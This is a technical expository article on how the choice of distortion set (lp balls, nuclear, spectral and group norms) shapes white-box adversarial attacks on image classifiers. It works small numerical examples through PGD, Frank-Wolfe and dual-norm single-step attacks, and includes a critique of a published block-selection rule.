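# How the choice of distortion set shapes white-box adversarial examples for image classifiers

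## Adversarial examples and the sets that bound them

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model makes a mistake on it. For an image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, the alteration can be too slight for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They computed faint changes to photographs that AlexNet, an early deep neural network, had classified correctly, and the network labelled every altered photograph an ostrich.

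Anyone who computes an adversarial example must first limit how far the altered image may stray from the original. The distortion set is the set of images this limit allows. Most researchers have used an $\ell_p$ ball, which contains all images within a fixed distance of the original under one of a small family of distance measures. Other sets can lead to different kinds of changes, such as a soft blur instead of fine noise.

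### The attack as an optimisation problem

An image is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness), with three numbers per pixel if the image is in colour. The classifier $f$ computes a score $f^i(x)$ for each class $i$ and predicts the class with the highest score. The loss $\ell(y, f(x))$, where $y$ is the true class, is a number that rises as the scores favour $y$ less. In a white-box attack, the attacker can also compute the gradient $\nabla\ell$, a list of $n$ rates giving how fast the loss changes as each pixel value changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) equates "white-box" with complete knowledge of the model and its parameters.

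The attacker looks for an altered image $x' = x + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, distinguish two versions of the search. The max-loss form fixes the allowance and asks for the most harmful image within it:

$$\max_{x'} \ \ell(y, f(x')) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \le \varepsilon, \quad x' \in [0,1]^n .$$

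Here $d$ is the chosen distance and $\varepsilon$ is the radius, or budget. The last condition, the box constraint, keeps every pixel value in the valid range.

The min-radius form fixes the harm and asks for the smallest change that causes it:

$$\min_{x'} \ d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{i \ne y} f^i(x') \ge f^y(x'), \quad x' \in [0,1]^n .$$

The first condition requires some wrong class to score at least as high as the true one. One can picture a ball growing around $x$ until it first touches the region where the prediction changes, so its shape matters here too, even though its size is not fixed in advance.

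Researchers mostly use the max-loss form to test a classifier at a stated radius, and they also use it in training. The min-radius form can be used for testing too, but its particular use is to estimate how much change each image can withstand. Liang and colleagues argue that this estimate is more informative than a pass or fail at a preset $\varepsilon$. The min-radius form is the older of the two. Szegedy and colleagues posed it in 2013 with Euclidean distance, the box constraint and a wrong class chosen beforehand. This is a targeted attack; an untargeted one accepts any wrong class. Because the condition on the prediction is hard to handle directly, they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the chosen class, and searched for a weight at which the label flipped.

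Neither problem is easy to solve exactly for a deep network. The loss has many local optima as a function of the pixels, so a gradient method can stop at one while a better one lies elsewhere in the set.

### Measuring a change to an image

For $p \ge 1$ the $\ell_p$ norm of a perturbation is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^n |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The $\ell_p$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes when $p=1$ and the Euclidean length when $p=2$. As $p$ goes to infinity, it approaches the largest absolute change, which is the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The $\ell_0$ measure counts the entries that change. It is not a true norm, because doubling a perturbation does not change the count. For colour images, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) counts a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes.

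Take a grey image of four pixels, $x = (0.2,\ 0.5,\ 0.7,\ 0.6)$, and three perturbations of it:

$$a = (0.3,\ 0,\ -0.4,\ 0), \qquad b = (0.25,\ 0.25,\ -0.25,\ 0.25), \qquad c = (0.25,\ 0.25,\ 0.25,\ 0.25).$$

All three satisfy the box constraint and have $\ell_2$ norm 0.5. In the $\ell_1$ norm, $a$ is smaller than the others (0.7 against 1), but in the $\ell_\infty$ norm it is larger (0.4 against 0.25). An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3 could therefore use $b$ or $c$ but not $a$, while one with an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.8 could use only $a$. No $\ell_p$ norm distinguishes $b$ from $c$, because these norms depend only on the sizes of the entries, not on their signs or positions in the image.

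Norms that do register arrangement start from the fact that one colour channel of an image is a rectangular grid of numbers, a matrix. Any matrix $M$ is a sum of simple patterns,

$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

Each term multiplies one vertical profile $u_i$ by one horizontal profile $v_i$. All profiles have length 1, the vertical profiles are perpendicular to each other, and so are the horizontal ones. The weights $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$ are the singular values of the matrix, and the number of non-zero singular values is its rank. The sum of the singular values is the nuclear norm, or trace norm, and the largest is the spectral norm. Both are Schatten norms, which apply the $\ell_p$ formula to the list of singular values. Setting $p=1$ gives the nuclear norm, $p=\infty$ the spectral norm, and $p=2$ the ordinary $\ell_2$ norm of the pixels.

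If the four pixels are arranged in a square with the first two on top, perturbation $c$ is a uniform patch, which takes one pattern to describe. In $b$, the bottom row is not a multiple of the top row, so $b$ takes two patterns to describe, and they have equal weight.

| Perturbation | $\ell_0$ | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ | Rank | Nuclear | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
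| $b$ | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| $c$ | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Flipping the sign of one pixel turns $c$ into $b$. This leaves every $\ell_p$ measure unchanged but raises the nuclear norm by about 40 per cent. A nuclear-norm ball of radius 0.6 therefore contains the uniform patch $c$ but not $b$. *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples* (Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang, 2020) proposed such balls as distortion sets for attacks.

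Group norms depend more directly on where the pixels change. The attacker divides the pixels into blocks, measures the perturbation in each block with one norm, and combines the results with another. A common choice is the sum $\sum_g \|\delta_g\|$, where $\delta_g$ is the part of the perturbation inside block $g$. With $\ell_2$ inside the blocks, perturbation $a$ has group norm 0.5 if the blocks are the two columns of the square, since only the left column changes, and 0.7 if they are the two rows. Kazemi and colleagues use the nuclear norm inside the blocks. In one variant, each of the three colour channels is a block.

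### One step of an attack

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to attack the max-loss problem. From the current image $x_t$ it moves a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, and then returns to the nearest allowed image:

$$x_{t+1} = P\big(x_t + \gamma \, \nabla \ell(x_t)\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size and $P$, the projection, finds the closest point that satisfies the constraints. (The name comes from minimisation; raising the loss is descent on its negative.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a version for the $\ell_\infty$ ball that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so that every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount before the projection.

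The distortion set affects the attack through the projection $P$. Suppose a gradient step has produced the perturbation $a = (0.3,\ 0,\ -0.4,\ 0)$ and the radius is 0.25. Projection onto the $\ell_\infty$ ball clips each entry to the limit and gives $(0.25,\ 0,\ -0.25,\ 0)$. Projection onto the $\ell_2$ ball halves every entry and gives $(0.15,\ 0,\ -0.2,\ 0)$. Projection onto the $\ell_1$ ball reduces the magnitude of each non-zero entry by 0.225 and gives $(0.075,\ 0,\ -0.175,\ 0)$, so the larger change makes up a greater share of the total than before. A small enough entry would have become zero.

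For many other distances nobody has a simple formula for the projection, and for the nuclear norm it takes a full singular value decomposition at every step. The Frank-Wolfe method avoids projecting. It asks which point $s_t$ of the distortion set $C$ lies furthest along the gradient, and moves part of the way towards that point:

$$s_t \in \arg\max_{v \in C} \ \langle \nabla \ell(x_t), v \rangle, \qquad x_{t+1} = (1-\gamma_t)\, x_t + \gamma_t\, s_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma_t \le 1 .$$

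The angle brackets denote the inner product, the sum of the entrywise products. The routine that finds $s_t$ is called the linear oracle. The new image is a weighted average of two members of $C$, so it stays in $C$ if $C$ is convex, meaning that $C$ contains the line segment between any two of its points.

The box constraint complicates this, because an oracle for the intersection of a nuclear ball and the pixel box is hard to compute. Kazemi and colleagues ignored the box while iterating and clamped the final image to the valid range. Clamping only shrinks the perturbation's entries, so it cannot push an $\ell_p$ norm over its budget, but it can push the nuclear norm over. For example, if the fourth pixel were already white, clamping would turn perturbation $c$ into $(0.25,\ 0.25,\ 0.25,\ 0)$, whose rank is 2 and whose nuclear norm is 0.56, up from 0.5.

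### Training, testing and proof

Adversarial training means training the model on perturbed images that an attack makes along the way. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a contest between the model's parameters $\theta$ and the perturbation,

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} \ \ell\big(y, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big) \Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The inner problem is the max-loss form, so the choice of set shapes the trained model as well as the attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had already tried a one-step version on handwritten digits. It cut a network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent.

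Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and radius. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended models, points out that this measured share is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might find a harmful perturbation that this one missed.

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated set changes the prediction. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, call a certifying procedure sound if it never certifies an image whose prediction such a perturbation can change. A sound procedure may still fail to certify an image that no such perturbation affects, so certified figures are lower bounds on robustness. Like figures obtained from attacks, they refer to one set at one radius.

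### How the $\ell_p$ ball became the default

Distortion sets were originally meant to contain only changes that people cannot see. If the ball is small enough, a person cannot tell any image in it from the original, and a classifier that changes its answer has made an unambiguous mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues argued for $\ell_\infty$ in particular. Digital images often store 8 bits per value and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, and a classifier has no good reason to react when every entry of the perturbation is below that precision. This argument does not cover the larger radii now in use. RobustBench allows 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and 4/255 on the larger pictures of ImageNet. These radii are justified on the grounds that the true label should stay the same throughout the set, which is a looser requirement than invisibility.

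Convenience also favoured the common $\ell_p$ balls, because projecting onto them takes little computation and results under a shared rule can be compared. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues described a set of "standard rules", with an $\ell_p$ limit on changes to a randomly drawn image, that applied to well over fifty papers on defences. They were unimpressed by the reasons for this limit. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, yet for most images it is a large change in every $\ell_p$ norm. Researchers had also not settled on which $p$ to use. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) argued that the right norm depends on the application, but Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary $\ell_p$ Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026),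 still found that researchers habitually took $p$ to be 1, 2 or infinity without examining the choice.

Defenders of the convention mostly concede the point about perception. Carlini and colleagues call the $\ell_p$ setting highly limited but value it for being well defined, and they think it almost certain that a model that fails there will also fail under realistic threats. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, treats norm balls as a toy game for basic research. These are reasonable grounds for studying $\ell_p$ balls, but they give no reason to expect results for those balls to hold for sets of another shape.

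### The norm-equivalence puzzle

There is a mathematical reason why one might expect the shape not to matter much. On a space of finite dimension, such as the space of images with $n$ pixel values, all norms are equivalent up to constants. For any two of them, $\|\cdot\|_A$ and $\|\cdot\|_B$, there are positive numbers $m$ and $M$ such that

$$m\,\|v\|_A \ \le\ \|v\|_B \ \le\ M\,\|v\|_A \qquad \text{for every } v .$$

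Any two norms on image space are equivalent, so every ball of one norm contains a smaller ball of the other and fits inside a larger one. Kazemi and colleagues observed that the choice of norm still affects attacks in ways that changing the radius does not undo. The type of ball influences the structure of the images that the algorithm passes through and the local minima towards which it tends. The journal version, *Minimally Distorted Structured Adversarial Attacks* (2022), illustrates this with PGD in an $\ell_\infty$ ball and Frank-Wolfe in a nuclear norm ball, which produce visibly different perturbations of the same picture.

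The equivalence does not strictly contradict this, because it compares lengths, with constants that may depend heavily on the number of pixels, and does not determine where in each ball the loss is highest. At the radii researchers pick, the solutions may not overlap at all. In the experiments of *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019), on four image datasets, no perturbation found in the $\ell_1$ ball lay inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball, or vice versa.

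But the illustration from Kazemi and colleagues changes the solver along with the set, so it cannot show how much of the difference comes from the set alone. A perturbation's norm also does not determine its appearance. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, capped the change to any single pixel value in three $\ell_1$ attacks, which ordinarily put most of their budget into a few large changes. The capped attacks often still fooled the classifier, with perturbations of about the same $\ell_1$ norm that were flatter and spread over many more values. The original $\ell_1$ ball also contained these flatter solutions, but the uncapped attacks had reached different ones.

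## Theory: the best single step under each norm

The simplest white-box attack computes the gradient once, at the original image, and builds the whole perturbation from it. If the loss were linear in the pixel values, this one step would solve the max-loss problem, and the gradient and the distortion set would determine the perturbation. The calculations below leave out the box constraint.

### Linearising the loss

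Write $G$ for the gradient $\nabla \ell$ at the original image $x$. For a small perturbation $\delta$ the loss is roughly linear:

$$\ell(x+\delta) \ \approx\ \ell(x) + \langle G, \delta \rangle .$$

The attacker cannot change $\ell(x)$, so the task is to make the inner product as large as possible while keeping $\|\delta\| \le r$. Every allowed $\delta$ is $r$ times some $v$ in the unit ball of the norm, and therefore

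$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le r} \langle G, \delta \rangle \ =\ r \max_{\|v\| \le 1} \langle G, v \rangle \ =\ r\, \|G\|_* .$$

The dual norm of the gradient, $\|G\|_*$, is the largest inner product of $G$ with any point of the unit ball. The linear oracle for that ball returns the point $v$ that attains this maximum. The best perturbation of radius $r$ is $rv$, and the predicted rise in the loss, or gain, is $r\|G\|_*$.

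*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) proves this as a lemma for an arbitrary norm and uses it to explain why adversarial noise does much more harm than random noise. When many pixels change at random, some changes raise the loss and others lower it, so they mostly cancel. An attacker matches the sign of each change to the gradient, so the effects add up. If all $n$ entries of the gradient have the same magnitude and every pixel changes by the same amount, random signs change the loss in proportion to about $\sqrt{n}$, and matched signs change it in proportion to $n$. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, matched signs therefore change the loss about 55 times as much.

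The sign convention for the oracle varies between papers. *Manifold constrained steepest descent for smooth and closed-set optimization* (2026) defines it as the point with the smallest inner product, so the optimal value is minus the dual norm. *Muon is Not That Special* (2026) keeps the name "linear minimization oracle" but defines it with a maximum. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, minimise because they study targeted attacks. Here the oracle always maximises, and $G$ is the gradient of a quantity the attacker wants to raise. In a targeted attack, that quantity is minus the loss for the target class.

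One example will serve for all the norms. Suppose that a grey image has four pixels in a square, and that the gradient at this image is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 4 \\ 8 & -3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Brightening any of the first three pixels or darkening the last one raises the loss. The radius is 1 throughout, which keeps the arithmetic simple but is far too large for a real attack, since it would let a pixel go from black to white. The step and the gain scale in proportion to the radius.

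### Limits on single entries

Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit each pixel has its own allowance of $r$, and what the attacker does to one pixel costs nothing elsewhere. The best choice is to use every allowance in full:

$$\langle G, \delta \rangle = \sum_i G_i \delta_i \ \le\ r \sum_i |G_i| , \qquad \text{with equality for } \delta_i = r\,\mathrm{sign}(G_i).$$

The dual of the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the $\ell_1$ norm. In the example, the step has rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and the gain is $6+4+8+3 = 21$. The pixel with gradient $-3$ changes as much as the pixel with gradient $8$, because the step depends only on the sign of each gradient entry. Goodfellow and colleagues used this one-step attack in training, and it is now usually called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Chen and colleagues recover it from Frank-Wolfe by taking a single full step.

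An $\ell_2$ limit restricts the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, and it reaches that value when they point the same way. The best step is therefore the gradient itself, rescaled to length $r$:

$$\delta = r\, \frac{G}{\|G\|_2} .$$

The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, so the gain is the length of $G$, which is $\sqrt{36+16+64+9} = \sqrt{125}$, or 11.18. The step is $G$ divided by this length, and has rows $(0.54, 0.36)$ and $(0.72, -0.27)$.

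With an $\ell_1$ limit, all pixels draw on one shared total. A unit of change to pixel $i$ raises the loss by at most $|G_i|$, so the attacker does best to put the whole budget where $|G_i|$ is largest:

$$\sum_i G_i \delta_i \ \le\ \max_i |G_i| \, \sum_i |\delta_i| \ \le\ r \max_i |G_i| .$$

The dual of the $\ell_1$ norm is the $\ell_\infty$ norm. In the example, the attacker brightens the lower left pixel by 1, changes no others and gains 8. On a real image, the valid range may not allow that pixel to change by the full amount. If so, an attack that respects the box constraint has to change more than one pixel.

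These three cases belong to one family. For $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity, let $q$ be the number with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. Combettes and Pokutta (2021), in *Complexity of Linear Minimization and Projection on Some Sets*, give the oracle in closed form, which in the maximising convention reads

$$\delta_i = r\, \frac{\mathrm{sign}(G_i)\, |G_i|^{\,q-1}}{\|G\|_q^{\,q-1}} .$$

The exponent $q-1$ controls how evenly the change spreads across pixels. In the example, the largest gradient entry is 2.7 times the smallest in magnitude. At $p=2$ the exponent is 1, and the changes to those two pixels have the same ratio. At $p=1.5$ the exponent is 2 and the ratio grows to 7.1, while at $p=4$ the exponent is one third and the ratio shrinks to 1.4. As $p$ approaches 1, the step concentrates on the pixel with the largest gradient entry, and as $p$ goes to infinity, the changes approach equal size.

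### Limits on singular values

A nuclear-norm limit acts on a perturbation's singular values much as an $\ell_1$ limit acts on its entries. To find the best step, write the perturbation as a sum of patterns $\delta = \sum_i s_i\, a_i b_i^{\top}$ with singular values $s_i$. Then

$$\langle G, \delta \rangle = \sum_i s_i\, a_i^{\top} G\, b_i \ \le\ \sigma_1 \sum_i s_i \ \le\ r\,\sigma_1 ,$$

because $a^{\top} G b$ never exceeds the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of the gradient when $a$ and $b$ have length 1. Equality holds if the attacker puts the whole budget on the gradient's leading pattern:

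$$\delta = r\, u_1 v_1^{\top} .$$

The step is a matrix of rank one, and the dual norm is the spectral norm. The gradient in the example splits into two patterns,

$$G = 10 \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 5 \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ -0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} ,$$

so its singular values are 10 and 5. The nuclear step has rows $(0.6, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0)$ and gains 10. The right-hand column stays untouched only because the leading horizontal profile here happens to contain a zero. On a larger image the singular vectors usually have few zeros or none, and the rank-one step then changes nearly every pixel. It is sparse in its number of patterns, which does not make it sparse in pixels.

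Kazemi and colleagues give the same answer, $+\rho\, U_1 V_1^{\top}$ for radius $\rho$, but they define the oracle as a minimiser, which would require a minus sign. Their algorithm still moves in the right direction because it minimises the negative of the classifier's loss and gives the oracle the negative gradient of that objective, which is the gradient of the loss itself. Anyone who implemented their definition instead of their formula would lower the loss.

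Under a spectral-norm limit, no singular value of the perturbation may exceed $r$, and each pattern has its own allowance, as each pixel does in the $\ell_\infty$ case. Expanding the gradient this time gives

$$\langle G, \delta \rangle = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i^{\top} \delta\, v_i \ \le\ r \sum_i \sigma_i , \qquad \text{with equality for } \delta = r \sum_i u_i v_i^{\top} = r\,UV^{\top}.$$

The attacker uses all the singular directions of the gradient equally, regardless of their strength. The gain is $r$ times the nuclear norm of $G$. In the example, the step has rows $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$ and gains $10 + 5 = 15$. The same matrix appears in Muon, an optimiser for training neural networks, where $G$ is the gradient with respect to a weight matrix. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) gives the derivation and credits Bernstein and Newhouse with interpreting Muon as steepest descent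 under the spectral norm. For the Schatten norms between the Euclidean and the spectral norm, *Schattor* (Ma, Zhang and He, 2026) shows that the step keeps the gradient's singular vectors and raises its singular values to the power $q-1$, just as the $\ell_p$ step does with entries.

All these answers follow from the rule that the best step of unit size is the gradient of the dual norm, evaluated at $G$. For instance, differentiating the $\ell_1$ norm of $G$ gives the signs of its entries. *Tensorion* (2026) notes that where the dual norm has a kink, and so no unique gradient, the oracle's answers are exactly the subgradients, the slopes of all the planes that touch the norm from below at that point. Kinks occur where several steps are tied for best. If two pixels shared the largest gradient entry, an attacker under an $\ell_1$ limit could use either pixel or divide the budget between them.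 If the two largest singular values were equal, many rank-one steps would do equally well.

The oracles also differ in how much computation they need. For the $\ell_1$ ball, the attacker only has to find the largest entry, which Combettes and Pokutta found to be about 100 times faster than a projection for long vectors. They found no significant advantage for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$, since those projections also have simple formulas. The nuclear oracle needs only the leading pair of singular vectors, which an iterative routine such as the Lanczos algorithm can approximate without the full decomposition that a projection requires. These comparisons are per step, and Combettes and Pokutta caution that a method based on projections may need fewer steps.

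### Limits on blocks of pixels

For a group norm $\sum_g \|\delta_g\|$ whose blocks do not overlap, the gain from changing block $g$ is at most $\|\delta_g\| \, \|G_g\|_*$, where $G_g$ is the matching part of the gradient and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. The block sizes share one total, as pixel changes do under an $\ell_1$ limit, so the attacker puts the whole budget into the block where $\|G_g\|_*$ is largest and takes the best step for the inner norm there.

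Let the blocks be the two rows of the example, with the $\ell_2$ norm inside each. The gradient has length $\sqrt{52} = 7.21$ in the first row and $\sqrt{73} = 8.54$ in the second. The attacker therefore changes only the second row, by $(0.94, -0.35)$, and gains 8.54.

Dividing the gradient into different blocks changes the best step. With columns as blocks, the lengths are 10 and 5, so the best step changes the first column by $(0.6, 0.8)$. This is the same as the nuclear step because the columns of this gradient happen to be perpendicular. Changing the inner norm also changes the step. With rows as blocks and $\ell_\infty$ inside, the dual norm of a row is the sum of its absolute entries, which is 10 for the first row and 11 for the second. The attacker again picks the second row, but changes it by $(1, -1)$. *A Unified Framework for High-Dimensional Analysis of M-Estimators with Decomposable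 Regularizers* (2010) presents these dual pairs together for use in statistics.

The best step changes only one block because the norm is a plain sum of the block sizes. Kazemi and colleagues also describe norms that combine the block sizes with an exponent above 1, and remark that these give up the sparsity between blocks. Under these norms, the attacker generally divides the budget among all blocks with a non-zero gradient.

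### Which block the group-nuclear norm selects

The group-nuclear norm of Kazemi and colleagues, which has the nuclear norm inside each block, serves to confine a low-rank perturbation to one part of the image. A positive weight $w_g$ for each block can make changes there more or less expensive:

$$\|\delta\| = \sum_g w_g\, \|\delta_g\|_{\mathrm{nuc}} \ \le\ r .$$

The best step follows from two inequalities in a row:

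$$\langle G, \delta \rangle = \sum_g \langle G_g, \delta_g \rangle \ \le\ \sum_g \frac{\|G_g\|_{\mathrm{spec}}}{w_g}\; w_g \|\delta_g\|_{\mathrm{nuc}} \ \le\ r\, \max_g \frac{\|G_g\|_{\mathrm{spec}}}{w_g} .$$

The first uses the duality of the nuclear and spectral norms inside each block, and the second replaces every ratio with the largest one. Both become equalities if the attacker selects the block $g^{\star}$ with the largest spectral norm per unit of weight, and makes there the change

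$$\delta_{g^{\star}} = \frac{r}{w_{g^{\star}}}\; u_1 v_1^{\top} ,$$

where $u_1$ and $v_1$ are the leading singular vectors of $G_{g^{\star}}$. All other blocks stay as they are.

The formula published in *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* (Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang, 2021) has the same step but selects the block whose gradient has the largest nuclear norm, divided by the block's weight if there are weights. The 2020 preprint and the journal version give the same rule. This rule does not solve the problem stated in the paper, because a rank-one step in a block gains only the largest singular value of that block's gradient, while the nuclear norm is the sum of all its singular values.

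Two blocks with equal weights show the difference:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Block $A$ has singular values 3 and 3, and block $B$ has 5 and 0. The published rule selects the block with the larger nuclear norm, which is $A$ (6 versus 5), but no perturbation of nuclear norm 1 in $A$ gains more than 3. By duality, the best block is the one with the larger spectral norm, which is $B$ (5 versus 3). The step in $B$ with rows $(0.6, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0)$ gains 5.

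Other work supports the spectral rule. An appendix to the 2020 preprint by Kazemi and colleagues itself gives the dual of a group-Schatten norm as the maximum over blocks of the conjugate Schatten norm. For the nuclear norm, the conjugate is the spectral norm. Ma and colleagues prove the duality for weighted blocks by the same double inequality, and the weights in their dual norm are the reciprocals of the originals. *Group Lasso with Overlaps* (2011) gives the corresponding dual for general weighted groups as the maximum over groups of the block norm divided by the weight.

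Adversarial examples made with this slip are still valid, because the step lies in the permitted ball, but the attack can be weaker than the set allows. If the blocks have rank at most $k$ and the weights are equal, the nuclear rule achieves at least a fraction $1/k$ of the best gain, since the largest singular value of a block is at least its nuclear norm divided by $k$. In the example it achieves three fifths. The two rules agree whenever each block of the gradient has rank one, as single rows of pixels do. They can disagree when the blocks are the three colour channels, because one channel's gradient may consist of many moderate patterns and another's of a single strong one.

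Weights affect both the choice of block and the size of the step. If changes in $B$ are weighted twice as heavily as changes in $A$ ($w_A = 1$, $w_B = 2$), the comparison is 3 against 2.5, and $A$ becomes the correct choice. If the attacker used $B$ anyway, the change could have a nuclear norm of at most one half. Kazemi and colleagues suggest smaller weights where neighbouring pixel values vary a lot, since people are less likely to notice a change in a busy region. A smaller weight gives the region a larger allowance, $r/w_g$, and makes it more likely to be selected.

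### Comparing gains across norms

| Norm that limits the step | Dual norm of the gradient | Step at radius 1 (rows) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | sum of absolute entries | (1, 1), (1, −1) | 21 |
| Spectral | sum of singular values | (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, −0.6) | 15 |
| $\ell_2$ | Euclidean length | (0.54, 0.36), (0.72, −0.27) | 11.18 |
| Nuclear | largest singular value | (0.6, 0), (0.8, 0) | 10 |
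| Row groups, $\ell_2$ inside | largest row length | (0, 0), (0.94, −0.35) | 8.54 |
| $\ell_1$ | largest absolute entry | (0, 0), (1, 0) | 8 |

The gains would come in this order for any gradient, apart from ties, because the unit balls are nested and enlarging a set cannot lower the maximum over it. Every perturbation with $\ell_1$ norm at most 1 also has row-group norm at most 1, and the same holds from each norm to the next one up the table. Since the six sets of radius 1 differ greatly in size, the table does not show that $\ell_\infty$ attacks are the strongest.

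We can compare the six steps more fairly by measuring them all in the same norm. The next table does this for each of three norms, dividing each gain by the size of its step in that norm.

| Step | Gain per unit of $\ell_\infty$ | Gain per unit of $\ell_2$ | Gain per unit of nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 21.0 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Spectral | 18.8 | 10.6 | 7.5 |
| $\ell_2$ | 15.6 | 11.2 | 8.3 |
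| Nuclear | 12.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Row groups | 9.1 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| $\ell_1$ | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

In each column, the step designed for that column's norm performs best, as the definition of the dual norm guarantees. The $\ell_\infty$ step ranks first in one column and last in another, so how efficient an attack looks can depend on the norm the experimenter uses to measure distortion.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues propose one way of matching radii within the $\ell_p$ family. If the changes to single pixels have a given typical size, the $\ell_p$ norm of a perturbation with $n$ entries grows like $n^{1/p}$. They accordingly set

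$$\varepsilon_p = \varepsilon_\infty\, n^{1/p} .$$

On CIFAR-10 this turns an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 into an $\ell_2$ radius of about 1.74. In the four-pixel example, an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 1 corresponds to an $\ell_2$ radius of 2 and an $\ell_1$ radius of 4. The gains become 21 for $\ell_\infty$, 22.4 for $\ell_2$ and 32 for $\ell_1$, the reverse of the order at equal radius. This order also holds for every gradient, because the matched gain equals $\varepsilon_\infty n$ times an average of the absolute gradient entries, and for $\ell_1$ attacks that average is the maximum. The ranking of norms by first-order gain therefore depends on how the radii are matched.

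Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of untrained networks with standard random weights, the matched gain grows like $\sqrt{n}$ whichever $\ell_p$ norm the attacker uses. The usual initialisation makes a typical gradient entry proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and $n$ such entries add up to $\sqrt{n}$. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 images at several sizes, enlarged from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels. The $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. Adversarial training weakened this dependence on $n$ and, when strong enough, broke it.

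### How far the linear prediction reaches

If the loss is linear, the step and the gain are exact at any radius. The step is also exact for a two-class linear classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the classifier's probability for the true class. That loss is curved, but it depends only on the difference between two linear scores and always rises as the difference shifts towards the wrong class, so the perturbation that shifts the difference most also raises the loss most.

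For a deep network the argument is an approximation. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, write the loss after the step as $\ell(x) + r\,\|G\|_*$ plus an error of order $r^2$. At small radii the gain, which shrinks only in proportion to $r$, dominates this error. They turn the formula round to estimate the answer to the min-radius problem. If $\ell_0$ is the lowest loss at which the classifier makes a mistake, the attacker needs a radius of about

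$$r \approx \frac{\ell_0 - \ell(x)}{\|G\|_*} .$$

With the example gradient and a required rise of 2.1, the estimate is 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$, 0.21 in the nuclear norm and 0.26 in $\ell_1$. Like the gains, these estimates can't be compared across norms.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested how much of a network's vulnerability the first-order term explains. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, some on adversarial examples and others with a penalty on the size of the gradient, then attacked them with PGD. Vulnerability, measured as the share of images whose predicted class an attack could change, followed the average gradient norm almost exactly, whatever the training method. The test radius was 0.5 per cent of the pixel range in $\ell_\infty$, about a sixth of the common 8/255, so the result is good evidence for small perturbations but weaker evidence for the larger radii in most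 benchmarks.

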